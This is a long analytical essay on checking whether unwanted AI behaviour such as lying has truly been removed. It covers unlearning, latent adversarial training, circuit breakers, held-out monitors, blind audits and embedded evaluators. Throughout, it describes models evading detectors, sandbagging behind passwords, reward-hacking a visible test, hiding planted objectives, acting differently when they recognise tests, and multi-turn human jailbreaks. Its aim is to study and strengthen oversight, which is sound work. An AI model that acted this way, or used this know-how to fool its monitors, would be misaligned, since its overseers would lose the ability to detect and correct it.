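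Mandal and Gottwald seem to conclude too much when they take the low ratios on digits as a sign that the data was successfully unlearned. A model returned to the state of never having been trained on the digit 1 should learn it as fast as the retain-only model, which would give a ratio near 1. A ratio of 0.27 means that unlearning left something behind that slows learning, and the model could still have hidden knowledge of the digit. A low ratio can also be misleading when unlearning damages the model. After gradient ascent, the model relearned nothing, but it had also lost the ability to draw recognizable digits.

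The same problem appears in models that handle both images and text. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) compared ten unlearning methods in *Open-MMUnlearning*, using combined scores between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent scored highest for robustness, at 0.881, but only 0.066 for general usefulness, compared with 0.444 for the retain-only model. A broken model resists relearning and most other attempts to extract knowledge because it can't answer anything well.

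Comparison with a reference model can also reveal a poor measure. On Chen and colleagues' combined score for forgetting, the model that still had all the knowledge scored 0.687 and the retain-only model scored 0.696, so the score hardly distinguishes the two. Eight of the ten unlearning methods scored higher than the retain-only model. A model can't know less of the material than one that never learned it, so the extra points must reflect something else, such as a general reluctance or inability to answer.

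Chen and colleagues also tested how well each measure distinguished models trained with the target knowledge from a matching group trained without it. Multiple-choice accuracy had an AUROC of only 0.604, while a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one reached 0.910. The best, at 0.991, was a statistical test that compares how a model rates right and wrong answers with how a retain-only model rates them. This test had an advantage because the group without the knowledge closely resembled the retain-only model. Its reliability score after relearning was 0.727, compared with 0.930 for multiple-choice accuracy, but the higher score matters little because multiple-choice accuracy barely responds to whether a model has the knowledge.

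The main drawback of a retain-only model is that it is expensive to train. Mandal and Gottwald left their largest image generator out of the relearning comparison because they would have had to train another from scratch. For a large language model that learned about nerve agents in pretraining, a retain-only version would mean repeating the pretraining on filtered data. A cheaper substitute is to fine-tune the model on invented facts, then apply the same unlearning method. The model from before the fine-tuning serves as the retain-only model.

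Testing unlearning on facts taught by fine-tuning is probably too lenient. When Deeb and Roger ran their test on invented birthdays that a model had learned through fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of their three unlearning methods, not far above chance. The same two methods had left pretrained knowledge largely intact. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse. TOFU and MUSE both teach their material by fine-tuning, so success on either benchmark may be weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge acquired in pretraining.

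## Checking latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs a model's activations during training, whereas relearning tests disturb a finished model's weights to see whether lost knowledge returns. LAT repeats two steps. It searches for a disturbance δ, of length at most ε, that brings out the unwanted behavior, then updates the weights so that the model behaves well despite δ. The part of the model up to a chosen layer, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the rest, g, turns activations into an answer. If y is the good answer, the loss is L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

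The search moves δ a little in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and shrinks it to length ε whenever it gets longer than that. Suppose a toy assistant has activations with two entries and lies whenever 3h₁ + 4h₂ is above 4. One question gives h = (0, 0), so the assistant tells the truth. With ε = 1, the search moves δ along (3, 4) to (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5, then shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). Now 3h₁ + 4h₂ is 5, so the assistant lies. If training raises the threshold to 6, no disturbance of length 1 can make the assistant lie on this question.

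### What the designer chooses

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used an untargeted search, which looks for whatever disturbance most increases the loss on the good answer. A disturbance that makes the assistant write nonsense can satisfy this search, even if the developer is only worried about lies. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted search in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They supplied an example ỹ of the unwanted answer and looked for the disturbance that made it most likely:

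untargeted: max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

targeted: min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

On Llama 3 8B, untargeted latent adversarial training protected against most attacks about as well as the targeted version or slightly worse, and it did much worse against two attacks. The targeted version requires the developer to know what the unwanted answer looks like.

The designer also chooses the layers, the token positions, how to measure the size of δ, and the limit ε. Casper and colleagues disturbed only the fourth of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by disturbing four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit, and they disturbed only the prompt tokens. Recent settings still differ widely. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) allows disturbances of length up to 6 and runs 16 search steps, while *Trusted Model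 Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) allows a length of 2 and runs 8 steps. The target can also be indirect, as in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), where the search is for disturbances that make a model agree with undesirable statements about personality.

### Where the circularity enters

LAT can lead to a circular check even without a probe. It trains only on failures its search can reach by perturbing the model's current activations on the training prompts, at the chosen layers and positions, with perturbations no larger than ε. If the developer runs the same search on the finished model and rarely finds a failure, this shows only that the optimization worked.

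In the toy model, the search finds no failures after training. But the assistant still lies in response to a prompt that gives h = (1, 1), because the sum is 7. A disturbance of length 1 one layer earlier can also cause a failure. If the next layer doubles it to length 2, it can raise the sum to 10. Conversely, the search may find failures that never occur in use, because it can reach activations that no real prompt produces.

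*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) comes close to this kind of circular check. It introduces a benchmark that adds random disturbances to a model's hidden layers, and a training method that adds the same kind of disturbances. It then evaluates the method on the benchmark's test portion. Using held-out examples guards against memorization, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model can withstand other kinds of disturbances.

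The choice of token positions can matter as much as the choice of layers. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied latent adversarial training for classifiers built on language models. They froze the model and trained a small correction to its activations. When the correction covered only the last token, attacks on earlier tokens still succeeded, because attention in each layer mixes information from earlier positions into later ones. For example, if the last token gives a weight of 0.3 to an earlier token with an uncorrected disturbance of length 2, a disturbance of about 0.6 reaches the last token. Correcting a longer stretch of tokens at the end of the input worked much better, but corrections in late layers were generally ineffective.

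### Results from 2024

The two 2024 papers mostly avoided the circular check. Casper and colleagues write that they were not aiming for resistance to disturbed activations. They tested for failures that LAT had not trained on, including backdoors, which are hidden responses that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They planted eight backdoors in an image classifier, trained it further on clean images, and tested it on 18 unfamiliar kinds of altered image.

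Casper and colleagues used a measure that combined accuracy on ordinary and altered images. On this measure, latent adversarial training brought a 68% larger improvement than adversarial training on the images themselves. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a visible patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature. These figures are for the best-performing layer, which they found by comparing layers on both kinds of accuracy.

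The results for language models were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in Llama 2 7B in two experiments with different training data. LAT removed the backdoors better in one experiment, while adversarial training on the embeddings (the numbers that represent tokens before the first layer) worked better in the other. Some settings of both methods made the backdoors stronger, which a developer who tested only with disturbed activations could have missed.

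Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on harmful requests, backdoors and unlearning. For harmful requests, they trained Llama 3 8B with disturbances to both its embeddings and hidden layers, then ran six text-based tests that the training had not used but that measured the behavior it had targeted. The original model gave harmful answers in 9% to 49% of cases, depending on the test. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to between 0% and 14%, and training with both kinds of disturbance reduced it to between 0% and 7%.

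The Llama 3 comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from LAT. On Llama 2 7B, embedding disturbances alone kept all six rates at or below 4.3%, which left LAT little room to help. The rates also depend heavily on the judge. In one test of the original Llama 3 model, one automated judge counted 9% of the attempts as successful and another counted 54%. The two judges ranked the training methods similarly, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the rates.

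The backdoor test was less similar to the training. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, leaving out the triggers and using general examples of harmful text as the target. A reward model from those other researchers then scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. On prompts with the trigger, four of the models originally scored between −12.9 and −4.6. Preference training alone raised their scores to between −8.7 and −1.3, and adding LAT raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. In the fifth model, preference training alone made the backdoor stronger, while adding LAT weakened it.

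This is a large improvement, but LAT did not fully remove the backdoor. Without the trigger, the same four LAT models scored between 3.9 and 4.3, so the trigger still lowered their scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Part of this drop may come from adding an odd string to the prompt. Running the same prompts through a model that never had a backdoor would show how much.

The unlearning experiment trained Zephyr-7B on biology documents and tested it on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, a format not used in training. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%, close to guessing. After up to 20 training steps on two examples from the forget set, accuracy rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. With RMU instead of gradient ascent, accuracy after relearning was 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it, but standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points make that difference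 uncertain. LAT seems to have made the knowledge somewhat harder to recover, though most of it was probably still there after gradient ascent.

### How the source of a direction changed the verdict

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the ordinary chat model, one with adversarial training on its embeddings, and one with LAT at layer 4. They measured how each version's activations differed between the harmful and harmless instructions in 100 pairs. In the LAT model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences, compared with 54% in the ordinary model and 49% in the embedding-trained one. Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread the representation of refusal across more dimensions, but it concentrated the representation in fewer.

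They then projected a refusal direction out of each model as it ran, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. A higher figure means that refusal survived better:

| Model tested | Direction from the ordinary model | Direction from the LAT model | Direction from the tested model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.4% | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding-trained | 24.0% | 13.7% | 38.1% |
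| LAT | 25.8% | 16.9% | 16.9% |

The LAT model refused most often of the three when all were tested with the same direction, whichever of the two it was, but least often when each was tested with its own. The last column changes both the model and the direction, so it doesn't compare the models under the same conditions. It shows how well each model's refusals withstand a tester who can read its activations, which is what matters if the developer releases the weights.

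Removing a refusal direction taken from another model can make a model look robust because that direction doesn't match the model's own. Suppose refusal lies along (1, 0) in the ordinary model and along (0.8, 0.6) in the LAT model. Projecting the ordinary model's direction out of (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0, 0.6), so 60% of the refusal signal remains. Projecting out the LAT model's own direction leaves nothing. A developer who kept using the old direction would make the same mistake as one who reused an old probe.

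But a mismatch can't be the whole explanation, since it would also make the LAT model's direction work poorly on the ordinary model. Removing that direction reduced the ordinary model's refusal rate to 10.8%, compared with 20.4% after removing the ordinary model's own direction. The LAT model's direction seems to capture refusal better in all three models. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the more concentrated representation. That is plausible, but the strongest direction's share of the variation rose only from 49% to 54%. Most of the extra concentration was in the second direction, and the test removed only one direction.

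With their own directions, the LAT and ordinary models differ by only 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.4, so this gap could be chance. The LAT model's difference between 25.8% and 16.9% is much harder to explain by chance. The study covers one small model and one way of removing refusal.

### Circuit breakers

LAT changes activations only indirectly, by training the model to answer well when something disturbs them. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed acting on harmful representations directly. They compare the new model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original and minimize a weighted sum of two terms:

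harmful text: max(0, cos(h_old(x), h_new(x)))

text to retain: ‖h_old(x) − h_new(x)‖

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If harmful text originally produced (3, 4) and now produces (4, −3), the cosine is 0, which satisfies the first term. An old probe along (3, 4) would read zero, but a newly trained probe could still detect (4, −3). Zou and colleagues suggest training a probe to detect when a circuit breaker has been activated.

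They checked the method partly by plotting these cosines for a harmful answer whose opening they had written for the model. The cosines changed sharply from layer 10 onward, and the training had acted on layers 10 and 20. The loss was designed to produce this change, so the plot shows only that training met its objective.

Zou and colleagues' behavioral tests were better evidence. Over ten kinds of test, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B, with less than a 1% loss on standard benchmarks. Training didn't use the attacks in these tests, though Zou and colleagues had chosen their settings using test cases from the same benchmark's validation set. When they trained on only one of six categories of harm, protection in the others depended largely on how similar they were to that category.

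One of the ten tests searched for disturbances to the model's input embeddings, and it succeeded in 15.7% of cases on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the test with a stronger search, and the success rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. Checking several answers per request raised them to 100% on both models. The test also reached 100% on models without circuit breakers, and it requires access to the weights, so it doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless against ordinary prompts. But the original rates were low partly because the search was weak. The same could happen with LAT if training makes the developer's search less effective without removing the failures.

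### Testing outside the training choices

To make the check informative, the honesty team has to test disturbances it didn't use in training. If it trained with disturbances at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, it can search at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, allow larger disturbances, and report the failure rate at each size. As with fresh probes, it should run the same search on the unedited model as a control.

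The team should also try other kinds of disturbance, since a model can resist one kind and fail quickly under another. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found this in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion weights. They combined circuit breakers with LAT at layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 to suppress knowledge related to biological threats. They then searched for disturbances at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 30, of which only layer 30 had been used in training. On multiple-choice questions, the combined method resisted these disturbances better than filtering the pretraining data did.

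When O'Brien and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppression quickly wore off. The same fine-tuning did not improve the scores of the filtered models, which had seen little of the dangerous material in pretraining, so the suppressed models must have kept much of the knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested eleven attacks on a range of unlearning methods. The attacks could undo every method, and fine-tuning was especially effective.

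The honesty team's claim is about what the assistant tells its users, so the most important tests use natural prompts. The tests should include long conversations, faults unlike those in the training material, and questions from people who haven't seen that material. The people or models that score the answers should not have helped choose the examples of lying that the search used as targets.

Outside testers can reach a very different verdict from automated tests. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers try to get harmful answers to 240 requests through an ordinary chat interface. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per request. The table compares them with six automated attacks, counting a request as a failure if any of the six succeeded:

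| Defense on Llama 3 8B | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |

GPT-4o had to agree with the human reviewers before a success counted, and it rejected about 11% of the successes they had accepted against LAT, so lenient scoring doesn't explain the gap. The automated attacks used a single message, while about 92% of the testers' successes across all the defenses in the study took more than one, so the effect of the testers' skill can't be separated from the advantage of a longer conversation. Some testers also reported that the LAT model refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one. A count of harmful answers would not show this.

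## Combining checks that can fail separately

A developer can combine several imperfect checks, but how much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same misbehaving models. Two checks are independent here if a misbehaving model that passes one is no more likely than other misbehaving models to pass the other. Using different tools doesn't guarantee independence. A probe and a language-model judge work very differently, but they may pass the same lies if both learned from the same labels. Two groups of human testers are the same kind of check, but they may miss different things if one asks the assistant about finance and the other about safety.

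### Two tests with a shared blind spot

In the earlier calculation, 10% of models were aligned, and passing a test that was right 90% of the time raised that share to 50%. Now add a second test with the same accuracy, and keep both out of training. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 81 of these pass both tests if their passes are independent. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 pass the first test. Let c be the share of those 90 that also pass the second. The aligned share among models that pass both is

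81 / (81 + 90c)

| c | Misaligned models that pass both | Aligned share among double passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 45 | 64% |
| 100% | 90 | 47% |

In the last row, the result after two tests is slightly worse than the 50% from one test, because the second test catches no further misaligned models but rejects 9 of the 90 aligned ones that passed the first.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which test to add. Suppose another test passes half of all misaligned models but only 5% of those that passed the first test. Then 4.5 misaligned models pass both tests, and 95% of the models that pass both are aligned. This test is more useful than the one with higher overall accuracy because it catches most of the misaligned models that the first test misses.

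A blind spot shared by all the tests limits how much adding more tests can help. If 2% of 900 misaligned models recognize every test and behave well during it, 18 will pass no matter how many tests the developer adds. Even if all 100 aligned models pass too, at most 100/118, or 85%, of the models that pass will be aligned.

### Measuring shared failure

Training against one check can weaken others that were initially independent of it. Researchers can measure this by training a model against one detector, then testing several held-back detectors on the cases where the behavior persists.

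*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes a 2026 experiment in which Aether Research trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write Python functions. The reward depended on one test that the model could see, so the model could cheat by writing code that only satisfied that test. Except in control runs, training also included a penalty that increased with one detector's suspicion score. The researchers compared six detectors. Four used a language model, either a weak one (AUROC 0.9) or a strong one (0.99), to read either the answer alone or the answer and the reasoning. The other two were linear probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so only changes in the text could affect their scores.

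The researchers distinguish evasion from degradation. A model evades a detector if its cheating gets lower scores than before, so that the old threshold misses it. A detector degrades if it gets worse at telling cheating from honest work, which the researchers measured as

d′ = (average score for cheating − average score for honest code) / standard deviation

Suppose a detector initially gives cheating an average score of 0.9 and honest code 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so d′ is 4. After training, the averages fall to 0.45 and 0.05 and the standard deviation falls to 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 now misses most of the cheating, but d′ is still 4, and a new threshold of 0.25 would catch about 98% of it.

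Training against a weak monitor degraded the probes. Training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. A developer might have combined a probe with a monitor on the assumption that they would fail separately, because one uses activations and the other uses text. The strong monitor was very hard to evade, and training against it made most of the other detectors better at separating cheating from honest work. The researchers write that they could not have predicted the direction of the effects between probes and monitors.

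A detector can also get worse without missing more cheating. In one run, the AUROC of the strong monitor that read the reasoning fell from 0.996 to 0.810 because the model's correct code started to look suspicious too.

Across the experiment, models seemed to evade the held-out detectors more consistently than they degraded them. If so, a developer could restore much of a detector's value by resetting its threshold after training. That requires labeled examples of the edited model misbehaving, which the honesty team may not have.

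These results cover one model, one kind of cheating and a few dozen runs, with wide error bars. The strong monitor was almost never fooled, so the estimates of what would happen if it were fooled are based on small drops in its scores. A change in d′ is also a different quantity from c in the calculation above. The researchers may switch to measuring how often a held-out detector would miss a cheating model at the end of training, which is much closer to c.

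Degradation usually took time to develop, so a developer could notice it by running a held-out check a few times during training. But stopping or adjusting the run in response would turn that check into a selection criterion. A developer could instead hold out two checks, using one during training and saving the other for a single test of the finished model.

### Planted behaviors and blind audits

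To estimate how often checks fail together, researchers need models that are known to misbehave. They create these models, called model organisms, by deliberately training a behavior into them. In a blind audit, investigators try to find out which models were trained this way and what behavior was planted, without being told either.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three teams found it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note that such tests are hard to repeat because auditors who have learned the answer can't take part again, so they replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behavior in two ways (with example conversations or with documents describing the behavior)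 and trained the model not to confess in two ways, which gives 56 models. The agent questions a model, uses one extra tool and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Many raw-text prompts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

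Steering toward honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. On the easiest type of model, tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

The Petri reports show why the average can mislead. With them, the agent found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. For a hidden concern with animal welfare, it succeeded in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60. We can estimate what a combination would achieve, assuming that separate runs fail independently:

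| Two runs | Deference found | Animal welfare found |
|---|---|---|
| Both with ordinary chat | 46% | 99.6% |
| One with ordinary chat, one with Petri reports | 74% | 97% |

The mixed pair does better overall on these two behaviors, although Petri is the weaker tool on average. The independence assumption is optimistic, since each figure pools four models, some of which may be hard for both approaches.

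AuditBench is too small to measure c precisely for a good test. A test that caught 90% of its 56 models would miss about six. If a second test caught all six, c could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level, and passing both tests in the earlier calculation would give 70% rather than 90%.

Auditors may also miss some planted behaviors because the models don't reliably show them. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed a screening with criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified model.

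Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior, and the agent isn't penalized for wrong guesses, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models alongside ones that sandbag, meaning they hide an ability during a test. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which performed worse unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 working hours to identify the sandbaggers from transcripts, prompts and probes. It classified one model correctly, missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

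With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the second team got two of five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. This matters for unlearning because Taylor and colleagues note that a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous ability may produce a model that merely underperforms.

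*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful audit at Anthropic. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the models. The researcher got all five right, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss.

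On its own, the automated audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but the averages and overall summary obscured them. If 1% of 2,100 transcripts show blatant sabotage, those 21 raise the average on a ten-point scale by at most 0.1, but a person can find some of them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so the results are little evidence of how well the audit would work on models that have.

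### From planted to natural behavior

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much such results depend on how a behavior was planted in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. They tried to make all models with the same quirk show it about equally often, but four interpretability methods still revealed it much more easily in some models than in others. The quirk was often harder to detect in models that acquired it during a reconstruction of their original post-training, which is closer to how natural habits arise, than in models that were trained separately afterwards. Benchmarks that use the second kind of model may therefore overstate how well these interpretability methods work.

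A tool's failure can also be misleading. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these small models with the logit lens, which translates activations into likely words. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Planting a behavior carelessly can damage a model, and a tool that fails on the damaged model might have worked on an undamaged one.

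A check's success rate on planted behaviors thus doesn't estimate its success rate on natural ones. It is more useful as a control. If a check can't find a behavior that a model shows openly and often, its failure to find anything in an edited model is no reassurance. The honesty team may also have natural examples of the failure it needs to catch, which would be better than planted lies. These are any versions from its own training runs that kept lying while the probe detected nothing. The team could mix them with the finished assistant and some models that never lied, and give them all to outside testers without labels. The testers' miss rate on the versions that the probe missed would estimate c.

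### What behavioral tests miss

A behavioral test directly measures the behavior the claim is about, but only in the situations it covers. If the honesty team finds no lies in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, it can be 95% confident that the assistant lies in fewer than about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of this size will find no lies 74% of the time, and a million conversations will contain about 100 lies.

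This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If a behavior depends on a trigger that the tests don't contain, more tests like them won't reveal it. In one AuditBench behavior, the model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and no tool that used activations helped. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of many conversations, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The model had invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

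Deception is also hard to label because the text often doesn't show whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake. DolusChat's prompts include background information that settles this, but real conversations rarely do. When Treutlein and colleagues had a judge look for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, it found some in the benign models too, though it found clear sabotage only in the saboteurs. An edit that removes the obvious lies leaves the cases on which judges disagree, so labels get less reliable as the edit gets better. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of honest answers and the assistant lies in 0.1%, about ten of every eleven flags are false.

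The third problem is that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the new model showed more signs of recognizing evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The experiments with the § symbol showed that steering a model toward believing it is in ordinary use works only partly.

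Another approach is to make the tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor the system prompts, tool definitions and code from real use. Their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, though the audits remained distinguishable from real use.

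A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test can pass the multiple-choice questions, the long conversations and the outside testers' checks, so c between any two of these checks may be close to 100%. This shared blind spot limits how much combining them can help. Monitoring the model in real use avoids part of the problem. Reading its activations might add a check that fails for other reasons, provided the edit could not have altered that check.

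### The case for behavioral evidence

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that readings of a model's internals won't persuade decision-makers by themselves. Suppose a deception probe fires whenever a model works on safety research, but nobody can find anything wrong with the work. Few companies would withdraw a valuable model for that reason, even if the probe had an excellent record. According to the essay, internal evidence can still lead investigators to an input on which the model does something plainly wrong, or support one interpretation of an act people have already seen. The essay also warns against searching too hard for such inputs, since enough searching might make any model look bad.

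The argument is about what will convince people, which isn't always what is true. A comment on the essay suggests that interpretability researchers should learn to explain their evidence better. Redwood Research is also writing about proving that a model is misaligned, while a claim of removal asserts that something is absent. The case for behavioral evidence is stronger for a claim of removal. One clear lie refutes the honesty team's claim in a way anyone can understand, but removal is only one of several possible explanations when a probe detects nothing.

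However, behavior may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward monitoring models from the inside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

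The way these tools are trained partly explains the caution. In the method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, one copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate rebuilding, so a useful description must carry information about the activation, but the objective doesn't require the words to be true in their ordinary sense. Agents with this tool still did better than agents without it at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Both copies start from the model under study and learn from its activations, so a tool trained before an edit could go out of date, as a probe can.

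This suggests that the honesty team should use translated activations to choose which topics to test, then test the assistant's answers on those topics. If the translations suggest that the assistant treats questions about refunds differently, the testers should ask it many questions about refunds. The answers would then be the evidence in the report.

### Who runs the checks

An outside assessor has less reason than the developer to stop looking once the result is good. But an assessor who reuses the developer's probe, labels and judge will repeat any mistakes in them, so outside staff don't by themselves make a check independent. An assessor who receives only the finished model can test its behavior, but can't find out which detector guided the edit, how many versions the developer discarded, or which test picked the final one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful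 external testing* (2026) argues for access throughout development, but for other reasons: a model can do harm inside the company before release, risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model, and models may recognize evaluations.

Two companies began to give outsiders such access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

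OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The assignments are narrower than a general right to investigate:

- According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight. The work covers training, evaluations and internal use.
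- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of the promise.

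For a claim of removal, the most useful term may be the right Apollo Research obtained to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Redacting the details of a training method may do the reader little harm, but redacting the fact that the same probe guided the edit and confirmed it would make the report worthless, and the reader would have no way to notice. Transluce's assignment also suits this problem because Transluce examines the evaluations themselves.

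### A reporting template

A report on an edit should let a reader who has never seen the model find the weak points. Five entries are enough. The right-hand column gives invented results for the honesty team:

| Entry | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The behavior, the model version, the conditions, and whether the claim also covers information | Version 7 denies a recorded fault in fewer than 1 in 400 conversations of up to 20 turns. No claim about information in the activations. |
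| Overlaps | The five items that edit and check may share, and every version that the team discarded | Probe A and its labels guided training and picked the checkpoint. The team discarded 39 versions. |
| Checks held back | Who ran each check, how often, and how far its failures coincide with those of other checks | Outside testers, once. Probe B, with new labels, once, on a frozen reference model. Of 30 discarded versions that still lied, 8 passed probe B, and the testers caught 7 of those 8. |
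| Results | Counts, results for the unedited model, and refusals or damaged answers | 2 lies in 3,000 conversations, against 410 before the edit. Refusals rose from 1% to 3%. |
| What would overturn the claim | Specific findings, written down before the tests | A topic or type of user for which the rate is above 1 in 400, or evidence that the assistant behaves differently when it recognizes a test. |

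Two lies in 3,000 conversations are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 420, so the counts just support the stated limit of 1 in 400. The estimate of shared failure is much weaker. One miss in eight suggests that c is about 12%, but it could be as high as 47%, so the two held-back checks deserve less combined credit than their separate records imply.

The last entry commits the team in advance. Without it, the team could treat each new lie as an exception, retrain on it, and report the same claim again. If someone finds a topic on which the assistant lies more often, the team should withdraw the claim, add the new version to the list of attempts, and test that version with checks the team has not used.
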